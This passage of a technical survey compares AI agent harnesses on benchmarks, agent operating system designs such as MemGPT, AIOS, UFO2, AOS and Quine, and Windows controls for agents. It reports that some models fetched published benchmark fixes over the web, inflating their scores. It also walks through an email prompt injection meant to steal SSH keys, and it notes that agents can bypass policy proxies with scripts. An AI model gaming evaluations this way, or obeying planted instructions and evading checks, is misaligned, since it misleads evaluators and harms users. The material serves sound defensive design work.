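
*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison so far, covering 54 benchmarks and 6,627 tasks, with three attempts at each task. After adjustment for benchmark difficulty, the best of the eight models scored about 45 points above the worst, and the best harness about 9 points above the worst, a ratio of 5.2 to 1. Each model ran in only two harnesses, Terminus-2 and its own maker's product, so the experiment cannot show how Gemini would do in Codex, or how large the interactions are between models and rival makers' products.

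*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that the harness made almost no difference. Its tasks ask an agent to sort 36 to 60 scattered records, such as meeting notes or comments on software bugs, into nested folders that match the arrangement in the source. Across nine models and five harnesses, the models' averages spanned 27.2 points, while the harness effects lay between −0.7 and +0.6. Three identical runs of one model-harness pair differed by up to 0.4 points, so many of the harness differences are about as small as the noise. This is probably because sorting needs little beyond reading and moving files. The researchers' own harness, with just five tools, did about as well as the four public ones.

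Liu and Han's study deserves the most weight on this side because it measured noise directly. They ran their seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then reran the same model-harness pairs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks (the median over pairs of runs), the same as rerunning with the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. When only one harness solved a task in the first run, it was no more likely than chance to be the only one to solve it in the second.

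A small experiment can miss a large difference, so Liu and Han also calculated which differences their data rule out, using the other 447 tasks and four of the models. In eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses on one model, the 90% interval excluded any gap above 5 points. Averaged over the four models, the gap between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was at most 2 points, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call to the model and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

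There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard set but by less than 2 on the larger set.

Costs varied more than scores did. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest for Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code was the most expensive harness for GLM-5.3-Flash, and it solved 41 of 90 attempts against OpenCode's 36, which is not a detectable gain. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the light harness mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, making 141 model calls per task compared with 104 for Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found an even wider spread on 50 terminal tasks, where harnesses differed by up to 40 times in tokens per solved task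 while success rates for the same model stayed within 8 points. Yao and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much in a harness called Nanobot as in OpenClaw, and completed fewer tasks. These studies reached different conclusions about scores, but all found large differences in cost or token use.

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) reports an effect of intermediate size. Its 420 tasks, written in Chinese, each involve one department of a simulated company. For example, an agent might have to find out who heads the design team and switch on that person's out-of-office reply. The researchers tested ten models in five harnesses, with two ways of presenting the tools, and ran each combination once. With the same model and tool presentation, scores in the best and worst harnesses typically differed by 8.6 points, with a range from 3.5 to 15.4.

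### Single runs exaggerate the spread

Taking the best and worst of several single runs produces a gap even if all the harnesses are equally good. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten reruns of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5. If 1.5 points is typical, the highest score among five equally good harnesses will exceed the lowest by about 3.5 points on average, and among seven by about 4. Noise alone could produce the smallest gap in *OfficePrism* and most of the smallest gap in *Harness-Bench*, which also ran each combination once. It could not plausibly produce the typical 8.6-point gap in *OfficePrism*, let alone the 39.2-point gap for Qwen.

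The number of tasks also matters. By Liu and Han's calculation, a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a difference of 5 points four times out of five. Even a fairly large experiment can mislead if it runs only once. In their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445-task set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Without the first run, they would have had to report that gap as a harness effect. Over both runs together, no difference was significant.

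The same problem affects the claim that changing the harness changes how models rank. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons. With 100 tasks, two runs and models only a few points apart, some of these reversals would likely occur by chance.

### The answer depends on which models are in the study

The share of variation attributed to the harness depends on how different the models are. GLM-5.3-Flash is closer to DeepSeek's level than Qwen is, having solved 20 and 18 of the same tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 18 in both runs of OpenCode. If GLM replaces Qwen in the two-by-two example above, the model's share drops from 82% to 55%, while the harness's share rises from 2% to 15% and the interaction's from 15% to 28%. These shares change even though DeepSeek's results, which contain by far the largest harness gap in the table, do not.

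Whether the model or the harness matters more depends on which models are compared. Shi and colleagues included models as small as GPT-5 nano, which guaranteed a wide range between models, while Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three that were almost equal. The medical study shows the effect within one set of data. On the patient histories, the variation between harnesses was 0.64 times the variation between models when all five models were counted, and 1.45 times when only three were. A company choosing between this year's top three models may well gain more from a better harness than from a better model, but one choosing between a frontier model and a small, cheap one probably won't.

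Weaker models tend to be more sensitive to the harness. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). In *InfoOrgBench*, the largest gap was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weakest models there. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of small models on terminal tasks, found that Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 in a harness designed for small models and 25.0 in the general-purpose OpenHands. Tmax-9B, another small model, did worst in Terminus-2, where the much larger GLM-5.2 did best. *Blind Spots* attributes this to Terminus-2 requiring the model to type keystrokes into a live terminal and follow a complicated format, which small models find hard. The smallest Nemotron model's trouble with a plain shell fits the same pattern.

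But the pattern has limits. On Harbor-Index, a set of 82 very hard tasks that Shi and colleagues selected from their larger collection, the strongest model, GPT-5.5, gained the most from a change of harness, solving 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. The six weakest models solved under 10% in either harness and differed by 2.4 points at most. A difference between harnesses is hard to see when a model fails nearly every task or solves nearly every task, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on Liu and Han's larger set, with 93% to 95%. Harness effects should be easiest to see on tasks that a model can solve some of the time.

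### Adapters and context limits

Running a harness on a benchmark requires an adapter, software that gives the harness each task and collects the result. A poor adapter alone can ruin a score. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han et al., 2026) tested the harness OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 programming tasks. It solved 19.3% with a bare adapter and 71.2% with a full one, averaged over three runs. (An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%.) With the bare adapter, the scoring program could not apply 69% of the submitted changes to the project's code. The full adapter collects changes directly from the edited files, so the wording of the agent's final message no longer matters.

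The full adapter raised OpenClaw's score to three and a half times its first value, though OpenClaw itself had not improved. Anyone who saw only the first score on a leaderboard would have blamed the harness or the model. When all seven harnesses in the study had full adapters, they scored between 62.9% and 73.1% with GLM 5.1. That 10-point spread is still considerable, but it is a fifth of the gain from OpenClaw's adapter.

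Limits on the context window can have a similar effect. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 programming tasks with the model Qwen3.6-35B. The first kept the full history in the prompt and stopped the run when the window was full, even if the task was unfinished. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled and told the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failed command. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the second configuration solved 72 tasks and the first solved 43. At 262,144 tokens, the gap was close to zero. Experiments with separate components of coding harnesses, described earlier, showed the same dependence on window size.

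Large windows do not remove the issue for every kind of work. Wang and colleagues built a small harness with a limit of about 65,000 tokens per call and an option to turn off summaries of the history. With summaries off, Qwen3.6 overflowed the limit in 67 of 72 attempts at web browser tasks, where the history grows quickly, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. The commercial harnesses, with their normal, larger windows, summarised the history in only 2 to 5% of attempts, so summarising can't explain much of the difference between those products.

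A single setting may be enough to reverse how a harness ranks with a given model. In *Harness-Bench*, OpenCode was the best of seven harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B, but in Liu and Han's study it was the worst of three for the same model. They traced the likely cause to a cap on the length of a single response. When Qwen reached the cap, Claude Code prompted it to continue. OpenCode did not, so 34 attempts ended there, and 33 of them failed. When the cap was raised on the affected tasks, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is consistent with this explanation but not statistically significant. The two studies also used different tasks, so the cap may not fully explain the reversal.

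### Open web access changes what the score measures

The published fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench and similar benchmarks are on the public web, so an agent with internet access can look up the answer. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the attempts that did so, 96% succeeded, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded all of these results and blocked the network for the runs they report.

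When the web is open, a score on such a benchmark partly measures whether the agent can search and whether the model chooses to. Finding an existing fix may be a useful skill at work, but it isn't what the benchmark is meant to test. Open web access also distorts comparisons between harnesses. A harness with a search tool will seem to make a model better at programming, much more so for Qwen than for Claude, and that difference would look like an interaction between model and harness.

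An agent may be able to find the fix even when the network is blocked. Zheng and colleagues found that the local version-control records in some test environments contained the project's later history, including the fix, and they deleted that history before testing. A harness can also be at a disadvantage because it lacks tools the tasks were meant to allow. Terminus-2 has no built-in web or image tools, which Shi and colleagues give as one reason it trails the other harnesses on some of their tasks.

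### What a score says about a model, a harness and their pairing

A single score describes one model in one harness, on particular tasks and under particular limits. That is enough for someone who plans to use the same combination for similar work. Claims about the model alone need results from more than one harness. Safety tests do too, because a model that fails at something dangerous in one harness may succeed in another.

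Zhang and colleagues accept two ways to compare models. Testers can run every model in the same harness, which gives a clean ranking for that harness only, or they can vary both the model and the harness and report how much each contributes. The second method requires at least two models and two harnesses, as in the grid above. Liu and Han would add at least one rerun. Zhang and colleagues also want every published score to come with a "harness card" listing the time and step limits, the tools, how the harness manages context, when it retries or stops, how it checks results and what permissions the agent has. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting how often the agent gave an answer at all, which would have exposed the ZeroClaw timeouts immediately.

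The cheaper method, testing every model in one standard harness, is good enough when the models' scores are far apart. No harness in Shi and colleagues' data could make up a 45-point difference between models. When two models are only 3 points apart, the method provides very little evidence about which is better, as the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in two harnesses show.

The evidence is mixed on whether models do better in their own makers' harnesses. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better on Harbor-Index in their makers' products than in Terminus-2. The advantage tends to disappear when the comparison is with other full-featured harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's hard tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. GPT-6.1 Sol got its lowest *InfoOrgBench* score in OpenAI's Codex. In the medical study,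 OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B failed every browser task in Codex but solved 26% of them in Claude Code.

A harness that improves results with one model may not improve them with the next. A 3-point gain advertised from one run on a single model is weak evidence that the harness is better. A difference that appears with several models and persists across reruns is worth taking seriously, as is a large difference in cost, which is easier to measure.

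Yao and colleagues tested how much it helps to match the harness to the model. They used some of their tasks to choose the best harness for each model, then compared these harnesses with a single one shared by all models on the remaining tasks. Matching raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points, but changed the average score by less than 0.2 points in either direction.

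## How do research designs divide the work between model and system?

In most harnesses, the model picks the next action and ordinary code carries it out. Some agent operating systems also give the model jobs that the kernel does in an ordinary computer, such as managing memory or coordinating other programs. Others let the model only propose an action, and code that the model cannot change decides whether to carry it out. Three of the eight main designs have not been built.

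### A model in the kernel's place

The 2023 design by Ge and colleagues gives the model the largest role by making it the kernel. Selecting what goes into the context window replaces memory management, and retrieving documents from long-term storage replaces the file system. Instead of driver code, the interface to a tool is usually a text prompt that describes how to use the tool. An agent's request reaches the model as text, and the model determines how to handle it.

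Ge and colleagues presented this design, with the model as the kernel, as a vision of future systems. It is weak at refusing requests. An ordinary kernel can refuse a request because it is separate from the program making it and follows fixed rules. If the model is the kernel, a rule such as "this agent may not read the payroll folder" is text that the model must interpret along with whatever document it is reading.

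### The context window as memory

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) turned one part of the comparison with operating systems into a working program. Operating systems have long let programs use more memory than the machine has. The kernel keeps some of a program's data in fast memory and the rest on disk, and moves blocks called pages between the two. When the program tries to use a page that is on disk, the processor interrupts it, the kernel fetches the page, and the program continues as if the page had been in memory all along.

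MemGPT treats the context window as fast memory and two databases as the disk. The prompt has three parts: fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can edit through tool calls, and a queue of recent messages that begins with a summary of older ones. Code called the queue manager copies every message into a database. With the paper's example settings, it adds a warning to the prompt when the window is 70% full, so that the model can save anything important. At 100%, it removes enough messages to free half the window and updates the summary. The version of GPT-4 in the tests had a window of 8,192 tokens, so the warning would come at about 5,700 tokens and the removal would free about 4,100.

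The model can bring removed messages back by calling a search tool. MemGPT checks that the arguments are valid, runs the search and adds the results to the prompt a page at a time. The model can also set a flag that makes it run again without waiting for the user's next message, so it can chain several searches. Code decides when to clear space, while the model decides what to note down, what to search for and when to stop.

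In one test, the model had to answer a question about a specific detail from five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly from a summary of the sessions and 92.5% with MemGPT. For the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, MemGPT raised accuracy from 38.7% to 66.9%. The comparison strongly favored MemGPT, because a summary may leave out the detail in question and MemGPT could search the full text. A second test used 140 pairs of codes, in which looking up one code could return another that the model also had to look up. GPT-4 alone got nothing right once there were three extra lookups. With MemGPT, GPT-4 handled all four levels of extra lookups in the test, but the newer GPT-4 Turbo began to fail at two because it stopped searching too soon.

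The analogy fails when something is missing. The processor stops a program that needs a missing page, but nothing stops a model that lacks a fact. The model has to infer that the fact exists and search for it, and Packer and colleagues found that it often stopped before going through all the results. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), uses the term "memory blindness" for an agent's failure to recognize that a fact it needs is in storage. Fetching too much is also a mistake because it fills the window with text the agent doesn't need. MemGPT later became the Letta platform, and Lin and colleagues list several systems that developed the idea further, such as HiAgent, which groups an agent's memories by subgoal.

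### AIOS and the model as a shared processor

Mei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *AIOS*, moved the model out of the kernel. They treat it as a processor core that many agents share, and they put a new kernel, made of ordinary code, between the agents and the model. This AIOS kernel runs on top of the usual operating system and relies on it to reach the hardware. Agents make requests through a software library, which turns them into AIOS system calls for generating text, using memory or storage, and running tools. The kernel has six main parts besides the model:

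- The scheduler keeps a queue for each kind of request and decides the order.
- The context manager saves half-finished output, so that the model can switch to another agent and come back.
- The memory manager holds each agent's recent history. When an agent has used 80% of its allotted space, the manager moves the items it has used least recently to disk.
- The storage manager looks after files and long-term memories.
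- The tool manager loads tools, checks the arguments of each call and limits how many agents can use a tool at once.
- The access manager checks whether one agent may read or change another's data, and asks the user to confirm irreversible operations such as deletion.

Suppose two trip-planning agents, A and B, share one model on one graphics card. Both also need a currency converter that accepts only one call at a time.

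1. Both agents send their prompts. The scheduler places two text-generation calls in the model's queue, with A's first.

2. The model starts on A's prompt. Under round-robin scheduling each call gets a fixed slice of time, and A's slice runs out in mid-sentence. The context manager saves the words produced so far. (If the model had not yet produced a word, it would save the calculations already done on the prompt.)

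3. The model works on B's prompt for one slice, then resumes A's sentence where it stopped. A's finished output is a tool call to convert 900 dollars into euros.

4. The tool manager checks the arguments, sees in its table that the converter is free, records that it is now in use and runs it.

5. B's output asks for the same converter while A's call is still running. The table shows that the converter has reached its limit, so the tool manager passes over B's call and looks for a later one that it can run.

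6. The converter finishes, the tool manager clears the entry, and B's call goes ahead. Each agent receives its own result.

The model chose the tool and the amounts, and the kernel set the order and prevented a collision. No part of the kernel checked whether A should be converting currency. The access manager would not have blocked the conversion, because it only checks permission to access other agents' data. Even that check looks unfinished, because the code printed with the paper looks for the requesting agent in that agent's own access list, when it should look in the list of the agent whose data it requested.

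The speed tests measured this kind of sharing. Up to 250 agents shared one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, which ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8b or Mistral-7b, and could handle one prompt at a time. Without AIOS, the agents sent prompts to the card with no coordination. When the card's memory ran out, a request failed and the agent had to try again. AIOS handled up to 2.1 times as many system calls per second. Mei and colleagues also compared two ways of scheduling, using Llama and a set of 164 short programming problems. All times are in minutes.

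| Scheduling | Total time | Average wait | Wait that 90% of requests stayed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIOS | 152.1 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| AIOS, first come, first served | 74.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| AIOS, round robin | 77.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The simple queue finished soonest. Under round robin, interrupting and resuming the model added about three minutes in total but shortened the longest waits. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from having a queue at all. A queue is useful when agents share a single card and nothing else coordinates them, but this result is weak evidence about agents that use a hosted model, since the provider normally manages its own queue.

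With GPT-4o-mini, AIOS raised agents' success rates on four benchmarks by only 0 to 2.8 points. Mei and colleagues attribute the gains to better-structured prompts, the check on tool arguments and fewer conflicts between tool calls. A good harness could provide the first two without a new kernel.

### UFO2 and UFO3

*UFO2* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, uses models at two levels on a Windows desktop. The upper level, HostAgent, splits the user's request into subtasks, opens the applications they need and starts an AppAgent for each one. An AppAgent receives a screenshot and a list of the buttons and fields that Windows reports through its accessibility interface. It picks an action, and ordinary code carries it out, using a ready-made operation instead of clicks when both are available. Exporting a spreadsheet to another format took five steps through the menus but only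 one call to an operation named save_as.

To save time, an AppAgent can plan several actions at once. Before each action, the code checks through Windows whether the button is still visible and enabled. In one example, the model planned to click Paste, Quick Style and Grid Filled. The Grid Filled button disappeared after the second click, so the code stopped and requested a new plan from the model.

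Protection against dangerous actions depends much more on the model. An AppAgent pauses for the user's consent when it identifies an action as risky, and users or administrators define "risky" in a prompt. The model therefore judges whether its own action needs approval. UFO2 can also work on a separate desktop inside a window, so that its clicks and keystrokes don't interfere with the user's. Programs on that desktop still run with the user's identity and credentials, so the separation doesn't reduce the agent's authority.

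The tests covered 154 tasks from a benchmark called Windows Agent Arena and 49 Windows tasks from OSWorld. With GPT-4o, UFO2 completed 27.9% of the first set and 28.6% of the second. OpenAI's Operator, which worked from screenshots alone, completed 20.8% and 14.3%. Screen agents now do far better, but the differences between versions of UFO2 are still informative. On the 49 OSWorld tasks, a basic version that could only click and type completed 8. Adding hand-written operations for Microsoft Office raised the total to 11, and adding help documents raised it to 13. The full system completed 14. Zhang and colleagues had written the help documents for the benchmarks' tasks, with step-by-step instructions, so ordinary users should expect less benefit from them.

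The evidence for the coordinating level is mixed. When Operator was the HostAgent's only worker, its score on Windows Agent Arena rose from 20.8% to 26.0%, partly because it received clearer subtasks and was shown only one window at a time. But the basic and full versions of UFO2 each completed only 2 of the 22 OSWorld tasks that involved more than one application, where coordination should help most.

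*UFO3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to several machines and separates planning from scheduling more sharply. A model turns the request into a graph of subtasks, each with a description, a device and a list of the subtasks it must wait for. Code called the orchestrator sends each subtask to its device as soon as the subtasks on its list are done. Whenever a subtask finishes or fails, the model can revise the plan, but it can change only subtasks that have not started, using a few fixed operations such as adding a subtask or removing a dependency. The orchestrator sends out no new subtasks during a revision, so no device starts work from an outdated plan.

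UFO3 completed 70.9% of 55 tasks its developers put together for a Windows desktop and four Linux machines. It took 31% less time than a version that ran the subtasks one after another. UFO3 also supports Android phones, but the tests did not include any. The orchestrator's checks keep a plan consistent, for instance by preventing two subtasks from waiting for each other forever, but they do not test whether the user would want the plan carried out.

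### AgentOS and AOS

Two 2026 proposals with almost the same name differ on whether the model belongs inside the kernel. *AgentOS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) would replace the desktop with a single place to speak or type. An Agent Kernel would interpret each request, divide it among several agents and pass their actions through MCP to an ordinary operating system that the user no longer sees. Skills that users define in plain language would replace applications. For example, a user could write a rule that checks every invoice from the finance director against a budget spreadsheet and drafts a payment authorisation if the amounts match. The Agent Kernel would turn that rule into a stored routine, so it handles both interpreting the request and choosing the computer's actions.

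Such a kernel can misinterpret requests, so Liu and colleagues include several protections in their design, which has no prototype. A "semantic firewall" inside the kernel would check incoming text for malicious instructions and outgoing text for sensitive data. It would also label data from untrusted sources and keep it from triggering operations such as password changes. The kernel would work in sandboxes and take frequent snapshots of the file system, so that it could undo mistakes such as deleting project files after a vague request to clean up. Snapshots can't recall an email or reverse a payment, however, and a filter that judges intent from language may be vulnerable to the same tricks as the model it protects.

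Sharma and Shah split their design, AOS, into three "planes". The model plans in the reasoning plane, the policy plane applies rules to make decisions, and ordinary code carries out actions in the execution plane. The model sits outside the trusted part of the system, which consists mainly of the policy engine, the code that checks and runs tool calls, the sandboxes and the audit log.

In the invoice example, the model would output a call to send_email with a recipient and three attachments. AOS would first check the form of the call, then whether this agent has permission to use the mail tool. That permission can limit recipients or times, or require human approval. AOS would also check for risks, such as confidential data leaving the company, and check the agent's budget. If the rules conflict or leave the case unclear, AOS refuses the call. It runs an approved call in a sandbox, checks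 the output, and records the decision and its reason in an append-only log.

A predictable verdict can still be wrong. If the rules allow the agent to write to any customer, a message to the wrong customer passes every time. Sharma and Shah accept that some rules have to rely on a classifier, for example to decide whether an attachment is confidential. The system then applies the rule predictably, but the classifier's answer may be wrong. They also warn that a series of permitted actions can together cause a leak. They have not built AOS, so nobody knows how often its checks would block legitimate work or how much they would slow an agent down.

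### Quine and the agent as an ordinary process

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) uses the existing operating system. Each agent is an ordinary process with its own process number. It receives its instructions as command-line arguments and its data through standard input, and it returns a result through standard output, as Unix commands do. Agents therefore combine with existing commands. In one example, an agent picks the failed logins out of a server log, and the standard tools sort and uniq count them.

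In Quine, a host program of about 3,100 lines runs inside the process, where it keeps the history and runs the tools. The model is a remote service with four tools, which run a shell command, start child agents, restart the agent or end it. Quine uses restarts to work within the limited context window, while MemGPT uses paging. Before the window fills up, the agent saves its progress in a file or in the process's settings, then replaces itself with a fresh copy that has the same instructions and input but an empty context.

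Ke reports demonstrations, not benchmark results. In one, an agent limited to eight turns had to find an unusual file among 1,000. It started ten child agents, some of which started their own, for a total of 36 sessions. In another, agents had to find passages in texts of up to 279,000 tokens. Agents that could restart succeeded on all eight samples, while loading the whole text at once failed on five.

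In Quine, the model decides how to do the task, including whether to delegate parts of it. The kernel can restrict or stop a runaway agent, as it can any other process, but it enforces only the limits that someone has set.

### Where the model sits and what it may do

In the table, a part is trusted if the design's main safeguards fail when that part misbehaves.

| Design | Where the model sits | What is trusted | Built and measured? |
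|---|---|---|---|
| LLM as OS (2023) | Kernel | The model | Described only |
| MemGPT (2023) | Processor that also manages its own memory | The model, for what to save and find; code, for moving text | Built; tests of recall and document search |
| AIOS (2024) | Processor | The AIOS kernel and the ordinary operating system | Built; speed and task tests |
| UFO2 (2025) | Applications, with a coordinator above them | The model's judgement of risk, and Windows | Built; 203 tasks |
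| UFO3 (2025) | Application that writes and revises the plan | The model, for the plan; the orchestrator, for its order | Built; 55 tasks |
| AgentOS (2026) | Kernel | The Agent Kernel with its firewall, and the sandboxes and snapshots | Described only |
| AOS (2026) | Untrusted application | Policy engine, tool-call checks, sandboxes and audit log | Described only |
| Quine (2026) | Remote service that an ordinary process consults | The ordinary kernel and the host program | Built; demonstrations only |

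Research designs disagree mainly over how much authority the model should have. A model that acts as the kernel can use every file and tool without permission, so restraint has to come from the model itself or from extra barriers around it. If the model runs as a program instead, it has to request access, and other code can refuse.

Liu and colleagues describe an attack that shows the difference. An email contains hidden instructions to fetch the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers. Suppose the model is fooled and tries to send the keys to the attacker. In Ge and colleagues' scheme, no separate component would stop it. In AIOS, the tool calls would pass its format check and run, unless the system classified one as irreversible and asked the user. UFO2 would stop only if the AppAgent, despite being fooled, still flagged the action as risky. The firewall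 in AgentOS might catch the instructions on the way in or the keys on the way out. AOS would block the attempt unless someone had given this agent permission to read the folder containing the keys and write to that recipient. With Quine, the outcome depends on whether the agent runs under the user's own account or a restricted one.

Moving the model out of the kernel is not enough by itself. AIOS and UFO2 both put code between the model and the machine, but that code mostly controls how and when an action happens, and seldom checks whether it should happen.

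There is a case for letting the model help decide which actions to allow, because fixed rules cannot tell whether a user who asked for a tidy workspace wanted the old drafts deleted. Liu and colleagues point out that once an agent has access to the files, ordinary permissions can't distinguish a legitimate action from a malicious one. A system could combine the two by letting a model veto actions that the rules allow, but never approve actions that they forbid. A mistaken veto would block some useful work, but a fooled model could not gain any authority beyond what the rules grant.

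### Do existing systems already suffice?

A sceptic could say that all the necessary parts already exist. Linux can isolate processes, cap their memory and restrict their system calls. Containers package programs with what they need, and Kubernetes distributes containers across many machines. Policy engines control who may do what, and agent frameworks run the loop. In AIOS's scheduling test, a plain queue had the best time.

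Ke accepts this argument's claims about operating systems but rejects its claims about frameworks. Frameworks such as AutoGen and CrewAI typically keep several agents inside one process, so a crash in one can bring down the others. Ke makes the same criticism of AIOS and UFO2. He calls them "Pseudo-OS Middleware" because they imitate in software the isolation that the kernel and hardware already provide.

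This argument is persuasive for isolation but less so for scheduling, because agents compete for model use, which the kernel does not manage. Two Quine agents would get fair shares of the processor, but they would spend most of their time waiting for a remote model, and the kernel has no record of how many tokens each one uses. Sharma and Shah warn that an agent can run up unlimited model use while it looks idle to the operating system. An ordinary file lock would be enough for agents A and B to share the currency converter, but a token budget needs a program that counts tokens. Quine's host program already does a small part of agent management outside the kernel by limiting the number of turns an agent can take.

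Sharma and Shah explain why each existing technology falls short. Containers isolate programs but keep no record of who delegated which authority to an agent. Kubernetes controls where a program runs, but not which actions it may take. A policy engine can judge whether an action is allowed, but it can't ensure that every action is checked before it runs. Frameworks tend to treat enforcement as optional. Yet they also explain how to build AOS from existing features of Linux and Windows, without changing either kernel. In their view, the missing part is a layer that connects these features to an agent's task and permissions.

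The invoice email shows how much the sceptic can achieve without such a layer. The kernel can detect a connection to the mail service but can't read the recipient inside the encrypted message. An administrator could restrict recipients today by writing a mail command that accepts only approved addresses, running it under a separate account that holds the mail password, and blocking the agent's other network access. This works well for one tool, but with fifty, each with its own rules, logs and way of withdrawing permission, the administrator would end up building much of AOS by hand.

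AOS would also need the network block. Sharma and Shah acknowledge that an agent can bypass their checks if it can reach a tool or the internet by another route.

Ke also points out that ordinary processes are bad at letting an agent undo a failed change while remembering why it failed. Restoring a snapshot of everything erases that memory along with the edits. Ke therefore argues that a system for agents should be able to reverse an agent's effects on the computer separately from what the agent has learnt.

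For one person with a few agents, separate accounts and a sandbox may well be enough. The argument for a common layer grows stronger with the number of agents, tools and people delegating work. It is still unproven, because neither Ke nor Sharma and Shah ran the same agents with and without such a layer to see what it prevents and what drawbacks it has.

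## What have companies built into computers, phones and servers?

Companies have shipped parts of this layer. Since 2025, Microsoft has given Windows separate accounts for agents, a register of the tools they may call, and containers that restrict what their commands can reach. All of these rely on the existing Windows kernel. Some are previews for testing, while Microsoft supports others for everyday use.

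| Windows feature | State | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy that checks MCP calls | Announced for a developer preview | May 2025 |
| Agent accounts and agent workspace | Preview, off by default | From November 2025 |
| On-device registry of MCP servers | Preview | December 2025 |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Generally available | By June 2026 |
| Microsoft Execution Containers | Generally available, except for an experimental type | 7 October 2026 |
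| Central management and separate identities for contained agents | Announced | October 2026 |

### A separate account for the agent

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes how Windows can give an agent its own standard account, so that it doesn't have all of the user's access. The user can then share a folder with the agent as they would with another person who uses the computer. Windows records the agent's actions under the agent's account. The first agent to use such an account was Copilot Actions, which clicks and types in ordinary applications.

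The agent works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It can operate a spreadsheet there while the user does something else, and it has only a limited view of the user's desktop. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a session is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine, which imitates a second computer. Only an administrator can turn the feature on, and it is then on for everyone who uses the machine.

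Microsoft changed the rules for agents' access to files during the preview. At first, turning on the setting let agents read and change files in six of the user's folders (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos), and the only way to withdraw that access was to turn the whole setting off. Preview builds from December 2025 have a page for each agent where the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. Each choice appears to cover all six folders, so a user who wants an agent to tidy Downloads also has to let it into Documents. Agents can't reach other folders in the user's profile unless the user shares them.

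An agent account can also open any folder shared with every account on the machine, and use any application installed for all users. To keep an agent from using an accounting program, for example, someone has to install the program only for particular users.

Microsoft's principles for these features call for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound". The preview's "always allow" option, which covers six folders, meets none of these requirements. Microsoft promised to add finer controls before general release.

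Because the agent is treated as another user, someone who tries to shut down the computer while Copilot Actions is working may see a warning that another person is still using it.

### The registry and the proxy

An account limits which files an agent can open, but many of an agent's actions go through MCP servers, and a server that handles mail can do harm without opening a forbidden file. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) set out two controls for calls to these servers.

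The first is a registry on the device where agents can find MCP servers. Microsoft calls the registered servers "agent connectors". To be listed, a server must carry a digital signature that identifies its maker, so that Windows can block it later if it proves malicious. It must also have a verifiable package identity, undergo security testing of its interfaces and declare the privileges it needs. Its tool definitions must not change while it runs, because otherwise it could offer a harmless tool when the user approves it and a dangerous one afterwards.

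The second control is a proxy, a Windows program meant to handle every call between an agent and an MCP server. It can check who is calling, apply the user's or the company's rules and keep a record. Users must approve each pairing of an agent with a tool, so permission for one agent to send email does not extend to another agent. Approval can also be limited to particular resources.

Microsoft explained that this is needed because access to tools makes attacks more dangerous. An attacker who plants instructions in a document that a simple chat program reads may get it to reveal some of its stored data. If the program can also call tools through MCP, the attacker may be able to run any code on the computer.

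The proxy is a sensible place for a check, but it handles only MCP calls, so an agent with a command tool can bypass it with a short script. Approving a pairing also does little to screen individual calls: once the user has approved the mail tool, a message with the wrong attachment looks like any other. Microsoft warned in May 2025 that the first private preview might not enforce all the controls. By December 2025, preview builds ran registered connectors inside the agent workspace by default and asked for the user's permission first.

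### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) limits what the scripts can access. It is a software library that an agent's developer builds into the harness. The developer writes a policy listing the files, network destinations and parts of the user interface, such as the clipboard, that a piece of work may use. The harness then runs the work in a container, and the operating system enforces the policy, which the agent cannot change. Logan Iyer, a Windows vice-president, said that an agent cannot be its own security authority (Exame, *A nova era do Windows*, 2026).

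In Microsoft's example, an agent that updates a website needs to change the site's code but only to read the server's configuration, so the policy makes the configuration file read-only. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, this limit holds whatever the model outputs.

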